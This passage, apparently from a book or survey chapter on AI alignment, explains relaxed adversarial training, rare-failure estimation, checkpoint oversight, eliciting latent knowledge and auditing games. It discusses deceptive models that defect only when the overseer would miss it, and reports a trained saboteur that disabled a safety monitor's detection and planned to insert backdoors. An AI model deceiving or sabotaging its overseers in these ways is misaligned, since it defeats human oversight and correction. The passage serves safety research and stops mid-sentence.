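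A model may also guide its behaviour by predicting the overseer's verdict, which Hubinger calls *acceptability modelling*. If the prediction is slightly off, the model will do things that it wrongly predicts the overseer will accept. It could also use the prediction to choose when to defect. Suppose the overseer overlooks 1 per cent of unacceptable answers. It will catch 99 per cent of a model's accidental failures, but no defections by a deceptive model that predicts the verdicts perfectly and defects only when the overseer would miss it. Hubinger thinks the overseer should see how the prediction developed during training and check that nothing shaped it for deception.

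### Estimating rare failures in language models

Hubinger's penalty requires the overseer to estimate the probability of failures that may never have happened. Researchers have since tried to estimate such probabilities for language models using statistical methods.

Counting failures doesn't show how close the model came to a bad answer when it gave a clean one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries. They found that if the highest probability is written as 10<sup>−s</sup>, each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply s by about the same factor. To take invented figures, if s is 6 for 100 queries and 4 for 1,000, the factor is two thirds. For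 10,000 queries, s should then be about 2.7, a probability of 0.2 per cent, and for 100,000 it should be about 1.8, or 1.7 per cent.

They tested this on Claude models, using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, it was that close 86 per cent of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries.

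This method improves on a pass-or-fail record. With a uniform prior, a model that passes 900 test queries still has a 99 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 90,000, so the clean record gives developers almost no information. But Jones and colleagues still assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their method also relies on risk growing gradually from one query to the next, and a model that waits for a specific trigger may not show this trend.

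The forecasts need a probability for every query, which is expensive to get by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with *importance sampling*. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

P(harm) = E<sub>x∼q</sub> [ (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x) ].

In this formula, x is an answer, p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to obtain it.

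The estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests that made no special attempt to trick the model, but across 10,000 directly sampled answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system might produce harm that such a judge would miss.

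Another approach is to move towards rare answers in small steps. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. They then correct for this bias. Using about as much generated text as 4.2 million direct samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling reached. They caution that the most extreme estimates might change substantially with more computation, though probably not by an order of magnitude. Reading difficulty suits this method because it varies by degrees. To study a property that is almost always absent, they say, researchers would need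 a substitute that varies smoothly. There is no obvious substitute when a model behaves perfectly until it sees its trigger.

The work closest to the 2019 proposal concerns rare inputs rather than rare answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), written with advice from Christiano, studied language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code, and tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then selected tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

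They tried two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. *Activation extrapolation* records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often such activations would fall in the region that produces the token. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

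Both kinds of method beat direct sampling. Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton were more interested in activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find an input that fails, so it breaks down whenever an ordinary adversary does, and training a model on the inputs it finds is adversarial training. Their example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate its probability as 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>. A method that estimates the chance of failure from a model's internals could, in principle, let developers train the model to reduce that chance without ever finding a failing input, which was also the purpose of pseudo-inputs.

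Importance sampling outperformed the other methods partly because of how Wu and Hilton scored them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scoring first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. On the same models and inputs, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the earlier activation method tended to overestimate them. They added a method that also works on activations but breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For instance, six steps that each have a 10 per cent chance give a probability of one in a million. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but more scattered from token to token.

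When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new activation method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An overseer looking for catastrophes might prefer that bias, but it would also cause more false alarms about safe models.

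All these tests concern a single token, which developers could filter out if it worried them. Detecting a deceptive model is much harder. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating its chance of catastrophe over a distribution of inputs so wide that it gives some probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment. In the RSA example, each prime factor has 309 digits, so a random string of that length matches a given factor with a probability of about 10<sup>−309</sup>. An estimator would have to distinguish that from zero, whereas the rarest events in these experiments had a probability of about 10<sup>−9</sup>. A pseudo-input that mentions the factors lets the overseer avoid estimating this probability.

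## An overseer built from the model it oversees

Every part of Hubinger's penalty comes from Amp(M), so the person has to investigate M with the help of copies of M. If M has learned a bad objective, the copies have it too.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger splits this difficulty into two problems. The *recursion problem* is how to keep a bad M from corrupting Amp(M). The *oversight problem* is how even an uncorrupted Amp(M) could recognise and correct a bad M. Suppose M gives advice on transit and secretly favours one construction firm. If the person asks copies of M whether M favours anyone, the copies may say no to protect the firm, which is a recursion failure. Alternatively, the copies may search M's parameters as carefully as they can and find nothing, because the preference is spread across millions of numbers. This is an oversight failure, and a team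 of trustworthy people could fail in the same way.

### Checking new models with an old one

Hubinger thinks people probably have to be part of Amp(M), at least early on, to make it more capable and better aligned than M alone. He also points out that Amp(M) only has to withstand the models that training could reach, not every conceivable M. A procedure that would fail against a thoroughly deceptive model is still good enough if it stops training from producing one.

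His remedy is to build the overseer from an earlier version of the model that the developers already trust. They save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at regular intervals and use the trusted version to search the recent checkpoints for the point where something went wrong. Suppose they trust M<sub>0</sub> and have since saved M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>8</sub>, and that a fault first appears in M<sub>6</sub> and persists in M<sub>7</sub> and M<sub>8</sub>.

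1. Amp(M<sub>0</sub>) examines M<sub>8</sub> and finds it unacceptable, so the fault entered somewhere between M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>8</sub>.
2. It examines M<sub>4</sub>, which is fine. That leaves M<sub>5</sub> to M<sub>8</sub>.
3. It examines M<sub>6</sub>, which is unacceptable. That leaves M<sub>5</sub> and M<sub>6</sub>.
4. It examines M<sub>5</sub>, which is fine, so the fault entered at M<sub>6</sub>.

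The developers go back to M<sub>5</sub> and train again from there, in a way that avoids the fault. Halving the range each time took four examinations, and with 1,000 checkpoints it would take about eleven. If M<sub>8</sub> had passed, the developers could have used Amp(M<sub>8</sub>) to examine the next eight checkpoints.

The search works only if a fault stays once it has appeared. If a fault appeared at M<sub>3</sub>, vanished at M<sub>4</sub> and came back at M<sub>6</sub>, the developers would still go back to M<sub>5</sub>, although M<sub>5</sub> might have traces of the earlier fault. The overseer's mistakes also vary in severity. If it wrongly rejects M<sub>4</sub>, the search ends at M<sub>3</sub> and the developers lose some good training. If it wrongly accepts M<sub>6</sub>, they restart from a model that already has the fault, but they can still catch it at the next round of checks.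 If it wrongly accepts M<sub>8</sub>, there is no search, and a bad model becomes the next overseer.

Hubinger's main assumption concerns that last case. He defines r as the smallest number of training steps after which a new model could deceive the old overseer into accepting it, and has the overseer check after r − 1 steps. In the example, r has to be at least nine. M<sub>6</sub> can be arbitrarily bad, as long as M<sub>8</sub> still can't deceive Amp(M<sub>0</sub>).

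Nobody knows r in advance, and a failed check looks exactly like a successful one. Checking more often leaves a wider margin but takes more computation, and it wouldn't help if the model became able to deceive within a single step. Hubinger also says little about how the second attempt at training should differ from the first. Still, the assumption is much weaker than the one in the original inductive argument, which required distillation never to introduce a fault. Here distillation may introduce faults as long as the overseer catches them in time. The time available depends on how good the overseer is, so Hubinger expects most of the difficulty of recursion to come from oversight.

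### Four conditions for oversight

Suppose, then, that Amp(M) is honest. Let ε be the highest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate. Hubinger lists four conditions:

1. If the overseer puts the chance below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's chance is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of that.
3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
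4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

The condition on the overseer's estimates requires a clear idea of what counts as unacceptable. Hubinger assumes that this distinction is clear enough for a model to learn. The overseer must also estimate how often deployment inputs will fit a pseudo-input α, and how M would behave on them.

Estimating how often such questions will come up is awkward, because whatever the overseer learns about deployment might also help M choose when to defect. But the estimate can be rough. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the overseer knows only that fewer than one question in 1,000 will contain the factors of RSA-2048. If it is also sure that M would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 of those questions, the chance that a question contains the factors and M fails on it is below one in 10 million, which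 is less than ε.

Estimating M's behaviour is harder, since nobody can write such a question and watch what M does. Hubinger gives two reasons for hope. A condition that M has no information about and can't test for shouldn't affect whether M behaves acceptably, so the overseer can ignore it. Amp(M) also contains M, so it should have information about every condition that M does.

The claim that the overseer can ignore conditions unknown to M is more plausible for deliberate triggers than for accidental failures. A model might give bad forecasts for one city because the city's spreadsheets have an odd layout, even if it has no concept of the city. The claim that Amp(M) knows whatever M knows is more important, and it holds only if the person can access M's knowledge.

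The two conditions about pseudo-inputs are easier to meet than they look, because the overseer can be uncertain by default. It should become confident in a model only if it understands the model well enough to have noticed a fault. A pseudo-input then doesn't have to prove that the model is faulty. If the overseer doesn't understand the part of M that handles large numbers, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough to keep its estimate above ε. A bad model would pass only if it made the overseer confident that nothing is wrong.

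The adversary benefits too, because it can propose any failure that the understood parts of an opaque model don't rule out, and can read the failure directly off a transparent one. Hubinger concludes that every bad model must have at least one moderately plausible failure that isn't hard to find. Shah, discussing Christiano's version of the plan in issue 81 of the Alignment Newsletter, still expected a guarantee to be hard to get, because the adversary has to find every vulnerability. But he thought that situations in which a model works against its overseer might form a more natural category than failures in general, and so be easier to recognise. He considered this an empirical question, and added that even success in every known case wouldn't rule out something like the RSA model.

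The fourth condition, that some model must pass, is the hardest to meet because the overseer defaults to uncertainty. An overseer that rejects every model meets the first three conditions perfectly, since it never wrongly calls a model safe, any pseudo-input convinces it, and the adversary always finds one immediately. Such an overseer is useless, and only the fourth condition excludes it.

A good model has to bring the overseer from its initial doubt down to an estimate below ε, which the other conditions should stop a bad model from doing. So the model has to be understandable and behave well. Hubinger says an acceptable model should at least be trying to make itself transparent, which ought to help but may not be enough. Even people who want to help can't explain how they recognise a face. The model also has to remain good at its job and not become too hard for training to find. Hubinger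 calls this condition the most critical, and thinks his approach has little chance if no transparency method can satisfy it.

### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still be unable to judge its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* calls this a serious obstacle to training by reward. In Shah's example, an agent tasked with writing original literature copies from an existing book. The overseer may be a far better critic, but it lacks information the agent has about the text and can't search every book, so it rewards the plagiarism.

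The overseer could also reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers an idea of Christiano's along these lines, in which the reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This can discourage a good explanation if it would lower the rating. A plagiarist that admitted "I copied chapter three" would be very informative, but it would lose more reward from the lower rating than it gained from the explanation.

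Christiano's solution was to require an overseer that knows everything the agent knows. Shah sets out the argument roughly as follows. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the reward be the overseer's best estimate of it,

r(a) = E<sub>A</sub>[U(a)].

If the agent chooses a<sub>1</sub> over a<sub>2</sub> because a<sub>1</sub> has the higher reward, then the overseer expects a<sub>1</sub> to be better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's estimates more than their own and the agent's should expect the same, and so should be content with the agent's choice. This argument assumes that the agent always picks the action with the higher reward, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

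The argument needs a definition of what it means for an overseer to know more than an agent. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, attempts to define when a question-answering system A knows more than a computation C. You can find out what A believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly. Christiano therefore allows every reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to C. For instance, if a chess program gives up its queen and you assume that it is trying to win, you can infer that it believes the resulting position is good. A method of ascription is unreasonable if the knowledge comes from the method rather than from C. Shah's example is a program that answers "yes" to every question. It answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to credit it with knowing that.

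Christiano then compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an observer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E<sub>A</sub> for A's, and E<sub>C</sub> for the ones ascribed to C. A *epistemically dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[ X | Φ ] = E[ E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ ],

where Φ is any sufficiently simple piece of information about E<sub>A</sub> and E<sub>C</sub>. If the observer learns that A puts the chance of plagiarism at 70 per cent and C puts it at 10 per cent, the observer's own estimate should be 70 per cent. Learning what C believes makes no difference, because A has already taken account of anything useful in it.

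No fixed system could dominate every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore gives the system, A, somewhat more resources than the computation, C, and in the practical version also lets A examine C. A family of such systems is *ascription universal* if it dominates every C in this way. He thought the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people, has this property. If it does, and C designs a computer with a backdoor, A will know about any backdoor that would work.

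The definition depends on an observer because Christiano couldn't find an objective way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. He couldn't require greater accuracy on every question, since even true evidence makes some estimates worse. Depending on an observer means that A has to know every fact the observer knows, and that trust could be misplaced. C might make an assumption that A reasonably thinks is silly, turn out to be right, and trick A by luck. Shah also notes that the definition doesn't exclude an overseer that relies on convincing but invalid arguments, as long as the observer believes them. Christiano called the definition preliminary and hoped for a better one.

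### Why knowing as much as M isn't enough

Hubinger considers full dominance stronger than relaxed adversarial training needs, because Amp(M) has to be trustworthy only on questions that matter for oversight. Nearly all of those questions are about M's internals, so he arrives at the narrower condition that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does.

An overseer can predict behavior that the model itself doesn't foresee, just as a neurologist can know that a patient is about to have a seizure when the patient has no idea. The cleaning robot with the mistaken belief about dirt has no harmful plan to report, but an overseer who understood its objective and its mistake could predict what it would do on learning the truth. Shah makes a similar point about the RSA model. Universality ensures that the overseer knows what the model knows now, but the model can't really be said to know that it will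 misbehave later.

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) reads Christiano's idea as a formal account of honesty, in which a system is honest if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs that an observer could reasonably ascribe to it. Christiano replied that his own definition differs because it compares a system with other computations, but that Hubinger's is probably the better approach in the long run.

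During training, a model might search for ways to betray its overseer, and later training might replace that search with a stored list of what to do in each situation. An honest model would have had to disclose the search while it was happening. The list contains no beliefs, so the finished model could count as honest and still carry out the plan. Shah concludes that the overseer has to dominate the whole training process, not just the finished model. This strengthens the case for frequent checkpoints, because an overseer that looked only at the finished model would have to work out the list's purpose from the list alone.

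### Knowledge that isn't in words

Christiano tested his definition on programs whose knowledge would be hard to extract. One of them predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. The simulation determines whether Alice, who is in the room, will lose her temper, so in some sense the program has that information, but it has no variable for Alice or for anger.

An overseer could follow every step of the physics and still miss what is happening between the two people. It also needs what Christiano calls a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that connects patterns of atoms with facts about people. It could test candidate rules against facts it already has, such as where Alice sat and when Bob spoke. A rule that correctly predicts thousands of these facts is probably right about the unknown ones too. Christiano hoped that finding the rule would not be much harder than finding the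 physics. The physics was accepted because it explains facts of this kind, so it must already contain part of the connection.

His other example is more alien. A program forecasts the stock market by filling in a square table of numbers. The table has to obey certain constraints, and among the tables that do, the program picks the one with the largest determinant. It then outputs the number in the top left corner. The table makes sense if each row stands for a statement and the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that statements i and j are both true. For instance, if statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3, one of the constraints is

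A<sub>12</sub> ≤ A<sub>13</sub>,

because statements 1 and 3 are both true whenever 1 and 2 are. The top left entry is the probability that the market rises. Another entry might be the probability that a large bank fails. But nothing in the program labels the rows, and it outputs only one entry.

Christiano argued that a careful reasoner could recover the labels because the right ones explain both why the table obeys those constraints and why the forecasts are good, which would otherwise need separate explanations. He called the discussion "pretty speculative" and didn't expect every successful way of reasoning to come with a neat argument for why it works.

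These cases are a serious problem for Amp(M), because the person consults M in words. Distillation trained M to produce certain answers, and a copy of M can report only what it has learned to report. A thousand copies of the room simulation are no better than one at reporting that Alice is angry. So Amp(M) can contain M and still lack information that M has, which Hubinger's argument about estimates assumed would not happen. The person would need some access to M besides conversation. Christiano suggested letting the overseer share the model's parameters or use tools for interpreting them, but he didn't think any of his suggestions would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism.

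The problem got its current name, often shortened to ELK, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has information about the tampering, but the predicted picture doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the model to report the information it has about events off camera.

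The obvious approach is to ask "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" and reward correct answers. But people can mark an answer only when they know what happened, perhaps because they staged the scene. In all those scenes, what a person would believe matches the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that training then does not favor telling the truth over telling questioners what they think is true. As with the two locker models, the two behaviors would differ only on inputs that training left out. Here those are the cases where people need the answer, because the tampering is too subtle for anyone to notice.

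ARC thought the core difficulty was learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's, which is again the search for a bridging hypothesis. ARC offered many possible approaches and explained more precisely why the problem seems hard, but did not claim to have solved it. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that even a partial solution would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. It would need to work only in the easiest cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model has learned and have words for it. These cases include whether somebody has unplugged a camera, but not the unlabelled rows of the forecasting table.

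Researchers have since studied the problem experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends ARC's approach, which it discusses alongside amplification as a way to supervise systems that people can't easily check. But a few years after ARC's report, EleutherAI wrote on its project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there was still no surefire way to find out what a trained model believes, and that the most common method was some variation on asking it.

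Researchers can test a method experimentally only on questions they can answer without it, but an overseer would rely on it for questions that nobody can answer independently. If success on the first kind of question is weak evidence of success on the second, the overseer should stay uncertain, and then even a good model can't pass the overseer's check.

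## Looking inside the model: inspection, training and architecture

Since M's answers include only what it has learned to output, the person in Amp(M) also has to examine M's parameters and the intermediate values it computes. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger used his proposal to ask which transparency tools would be enough to show that a good model is good, and which of those would be easiest to build.

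### Three routes and four readings

Hubinger lists three ways to make M understandable:

- *Inspection* applies tools to the trained network. An early example is the activation atlas of Carter and colleagues, a map of the visual features that an image classifier responds to.
- *Training* rewards the model for being easy to understand. For instance, developers could add a term to the loss that grows whenever an inspector fails to predict M's answer from its internal values.
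- *Architecture* means choosing a design that is readable from the start. An extreme case is a cost forecast that adds a fixed sum, a price per kilometre of track and a price per station. Anyone can read the three numbers, but such a simple formula will miss a great deal.

He expected to need some combination of all three, and it would have to keep working as models grew larger and more complicated.

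Take the transit adviser that secretly favours one construction firm. Hubinger names four kinds of information that an overseer would want to read from such a model:

1. *Its knowledge*, meaning the facts that go into an answer, including those the answer leaves out. The adviser may have worked out which firm will win the contract for each design.
2. *What drives its decisions.* If the adviser is honest only while the firm has plenty of work, the overseer should be able to see how strongly its answers depend on the firm's order book.
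3. *What it would do in situations that nobody can produce*, such as a question containing the factors of RSA-2048.
4. *Its objective*, if it searches through possible answers. This is the score by which it chooses among them, and here the score includes the firm's revenue.

If M is a search guided by one objective, an overseer who knows that objective and M's beliefs can predict much of what M will do, as with the cleaning robot. But if M is a large collection of habits, there may be no objective to find, and the overseer would have to predict M's behavior in a new situation from the habits themselves. Hubinger sketched one scheme for each possibility.

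### A model in three parts

The first scheme assumes that the most capable models will be those that carry out a highly coherent search. Such a model should divide into a world model W, an objective O and a search procedure. In the simplest case,

M(q) = argmax<sub>a</sub> O( W(q, a) ).

W predicts what will happen if the model gives answer a to question q, O scores the prediction, and the search procedure looks for the answer with the best score.

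The scheme uses all three routes. Developers build the network with a separate module for each part. They inspect the trained network to check that each part is confined to its own module; for example, they check that no second objective has formed inside the world model. They also reward the model during training for passing that inspection. The overseer can then read the objective directly and judge whether it is the right one.

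The world model and the search procedure need to pass only a weaker test, which is that they must be *value-neutral*, meaning they don't favour one set of values over another. The overseer therefore doesn't have to judge whether each of perhaps millions of facts is good or bad. The test is still necessary, because a model with a good objective can give biased advice. Suppose the adviser's objective is to minimise the cost to the city. It will still recommend the favoured firm if its world model predicts large overruns for every competitor, or if its search procedure never considers a plan that leaves the firm out.

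Attaching other objectives to the same world model and search procedure could reveal such a bias. If the search finds a nearly perfect plan for raising the favoured firm's revenue but a poor one for any other firm's, something is wrong. Hubinger suggests adapting *impact measures*, which researchers had developed to estimate how far an action advantages some values over others. He names attainable utility preservation and relative reachability as candidates. But any such test will also pick up ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge. A world model trained mostly on railway data will be more useful to people who like trains than to people who like buses, even if it has no hidden preference.

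In an opinion he drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah guessed that there are many ways to achieve intelligent cognition that don't easily factor into a world model, a search and an objective. He was happy for researchers to study a system with these parts to gain insight, but worried about proposing it as an actual plan. Someone replied that the decomposition was only a minor part of the post. Shah then found that he couldn't clearly say what bothered him, so he withdrew the opinion.

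If intelligence can't be divided cleanly into separate modules, training will either produce a weaker model or spread each function across all the modules, and the inspection will then reject good models along with bad ones. The Leela network is an awkward case for the scheme because it is hard to say whether the caution that overrode its look-ahead belongs to the world model, the search or the objective.

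### A predictor without an objective

In Hubinger's second scheme, developers design a network to contain only a world model, train it purely to predict data, and inspect it to confirm that it hasn't also learned to search. They can again reward the network for being easy to inspect. This scheme doesn't need the assumption about coherent search.

A pure predictor doesn't recommend anything, so amplification has to change. The person uses inspection tools to find out what M has learned about, for example, bus frequency and car ownership, and then decides which transit design is better instead of asking M. Hubinger worried about whether people working this way could compete with systems that act on their own.

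Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at OpenAI, had a similar idea called *microscope AI*. Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah confirmed that the account was pretty accurate. Olah gave the example of Google Translate, which people normally use for its translations, whereas a microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. He agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

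Filan later proposed Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been publicly available for some time, and human players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. He wasn't sure whether inspection doesn't work or few people had tried it.

Hubinger thought the world model would be one of the easiest parts of a network to extract, since it should have the most *mutual information* with the world, meaning that an observer could learn the most about the world from its internal values. Looking for mutual information might help an overseer find knowledge, but it can't show that a network contains no search. A part that makes plans also carries information about the world, because good plans depend on the facts.

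A reader raised a more basic objection, that accurate prediction may itself require search. For example, a model predicting Apple's share price on the day the company reveals a new iPhone might have to estimate whether Apple's engineers have overcome some technical problem, and a powerful enough model might do this by searching for a solution itself. Another reader suggested that such a model could use search and still have a passive relationship to the world, but cautioned that Hubinger might have meant something different.

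Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the Olah post, said a microscope is safe because it doesn't model the consequences of its own outputs, which would rule out manipulation and deceit. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from myopia. On that view, an inspector could accept a model that searches for solutions to Apple's problem, but not one that searches for outputs that would influence its reader. This requirement is more realistic than forbidding search altogether, but it is harder to check, because a model that can work out what engineers will do can probably work out what its reader will do too.

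Byrnes also doubted that training a predictor was entirely safe. He half-joked about burying the computer in a bunker until training was over, then cutting the power and digging it out to inspect it. Even then, he thought, an ambitious misaligned system might have left traps on the hard drive for the people who examined it. Hubinger agreed that concerns remained, but thought learning to predict data seemed much safer than learning from rewards.

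### How much of a network people can understand

Both schemes require an unusually thorough understanding of a network. Unlike many safety researchers, Chris Olah thought this was possible. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares his aim to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it with enough work, perhaps by examining every neuron.

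He also expected some networks to become easier to interpret as they improved. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. More capable models have clearer concepts, and he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He guessed that this trend would continue until about human level, after which models would use concepts that were still clear but alien to people. Hubinger thought an amplified overseer might be able to understand models beyond that point.

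Filan found the evidence for this weak. The classifiers seemed to use nearly human concepts, but nobody knew in detail how the networks built them. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People have many simple concepts that neuroscientists can't recover from the wiring of a brain. Olah's team had since worked out some mechanisms inside image classifiers by manually inspecting weights and neurons, an approach Filan didn't expect to scale.

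Wei Dai asked what it means for readable code to be faithful to a network. Gabriel Goh of Olah's team offered a working definition in which the readable version can replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. It can therefore leave out parts that don't affect accuracy. This standard is sensible for understanding how a network usually works, but wrong for a worst-case guarantee. The locker model's exception for one arrangement in 54 billion has no measurable effect on accuracy, so a readable version could omit it and still count as faithful.

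### Auditing games

Olah's team measured its progress with an *auditing game*. One researcher secretly modified an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to use interpretability tools to identify the change, without looking at the pictures the classifier got wrong.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed such games as a way to test audits of language models. A red team trains a model to have a known problem, in this case a goal that the model also learns to keep secret, and auditors try to find it. The first auditors were teams of human researchers. But people can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics.

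Marks, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the job to AI agents. They built three:

- An investigator can talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.
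- An evaluator builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
- A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

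In one investigation, interpretability tools gave the agent a clue about what was driving a model's decisions, leading it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this by asking for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water. The hidden-goal game is about the fourth reading, the objective, but here too the investigator inferred the goal from several kinds of evidence. Marks and colleagues found that both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning.

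These agents can find faults, but their failure to find one is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose an investigator catches any model with a hidden goal 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, which is generous. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of having such a goal before the audit, the chance is still about 37 per cent after a clean result. The success rate could also be much lower on an unfamiliar model. Marks and colleagues used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator and to test it, and they warn that implanted behaviours may not resemble those that arise on their own.

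Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader test, *AuditBench*. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to someone. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and examined its replies. The agent's success also varied greatly with how the behaviour was trained into the model, so a good result on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

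In most of these games the auditor knows there is something to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, its developer, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts across the five models. Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur. In one transcript, a saboteur's supposed fix for a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

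The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two individually, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning and used none of the interpretability tools Hubinger had in mind. It also tested only models that had not learned to hide their sabotage.

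The result for the benign models matters most for certification. Bowman put the chance that they were saboteurs below 50 per cent, but not at zero, because they had done some suspicious things. A longer audit would have followed these up, and both models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. But an overseer needs good models to pass with a very low estimate of risk, such as one in a million, and Bowman's conclusion that these models were probably not saboteurs falls far short of that.

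Bowman missed one piece of evidence that is especially relevant to distillation. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, let it reason privately, and then trained on its actions with the instruction and the reasoning removed. When they later prompted one saboteur with "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The saboteur had apparently learned the instructed model's aim as well as its actions, which Treutlein and colleagues suggest may be a case of subliminal learning.

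### Reading words that a model hasn't said

The most direct attempt to read a large model's unspoken reasoning came in July 2026, with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues. They studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, looking for activations that make the model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it ever says it.

A language model represents each position in a text by a long list of numbers, h, which it updates layer by layer. The final version determines the next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to h at layer ℓ affects the final version at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

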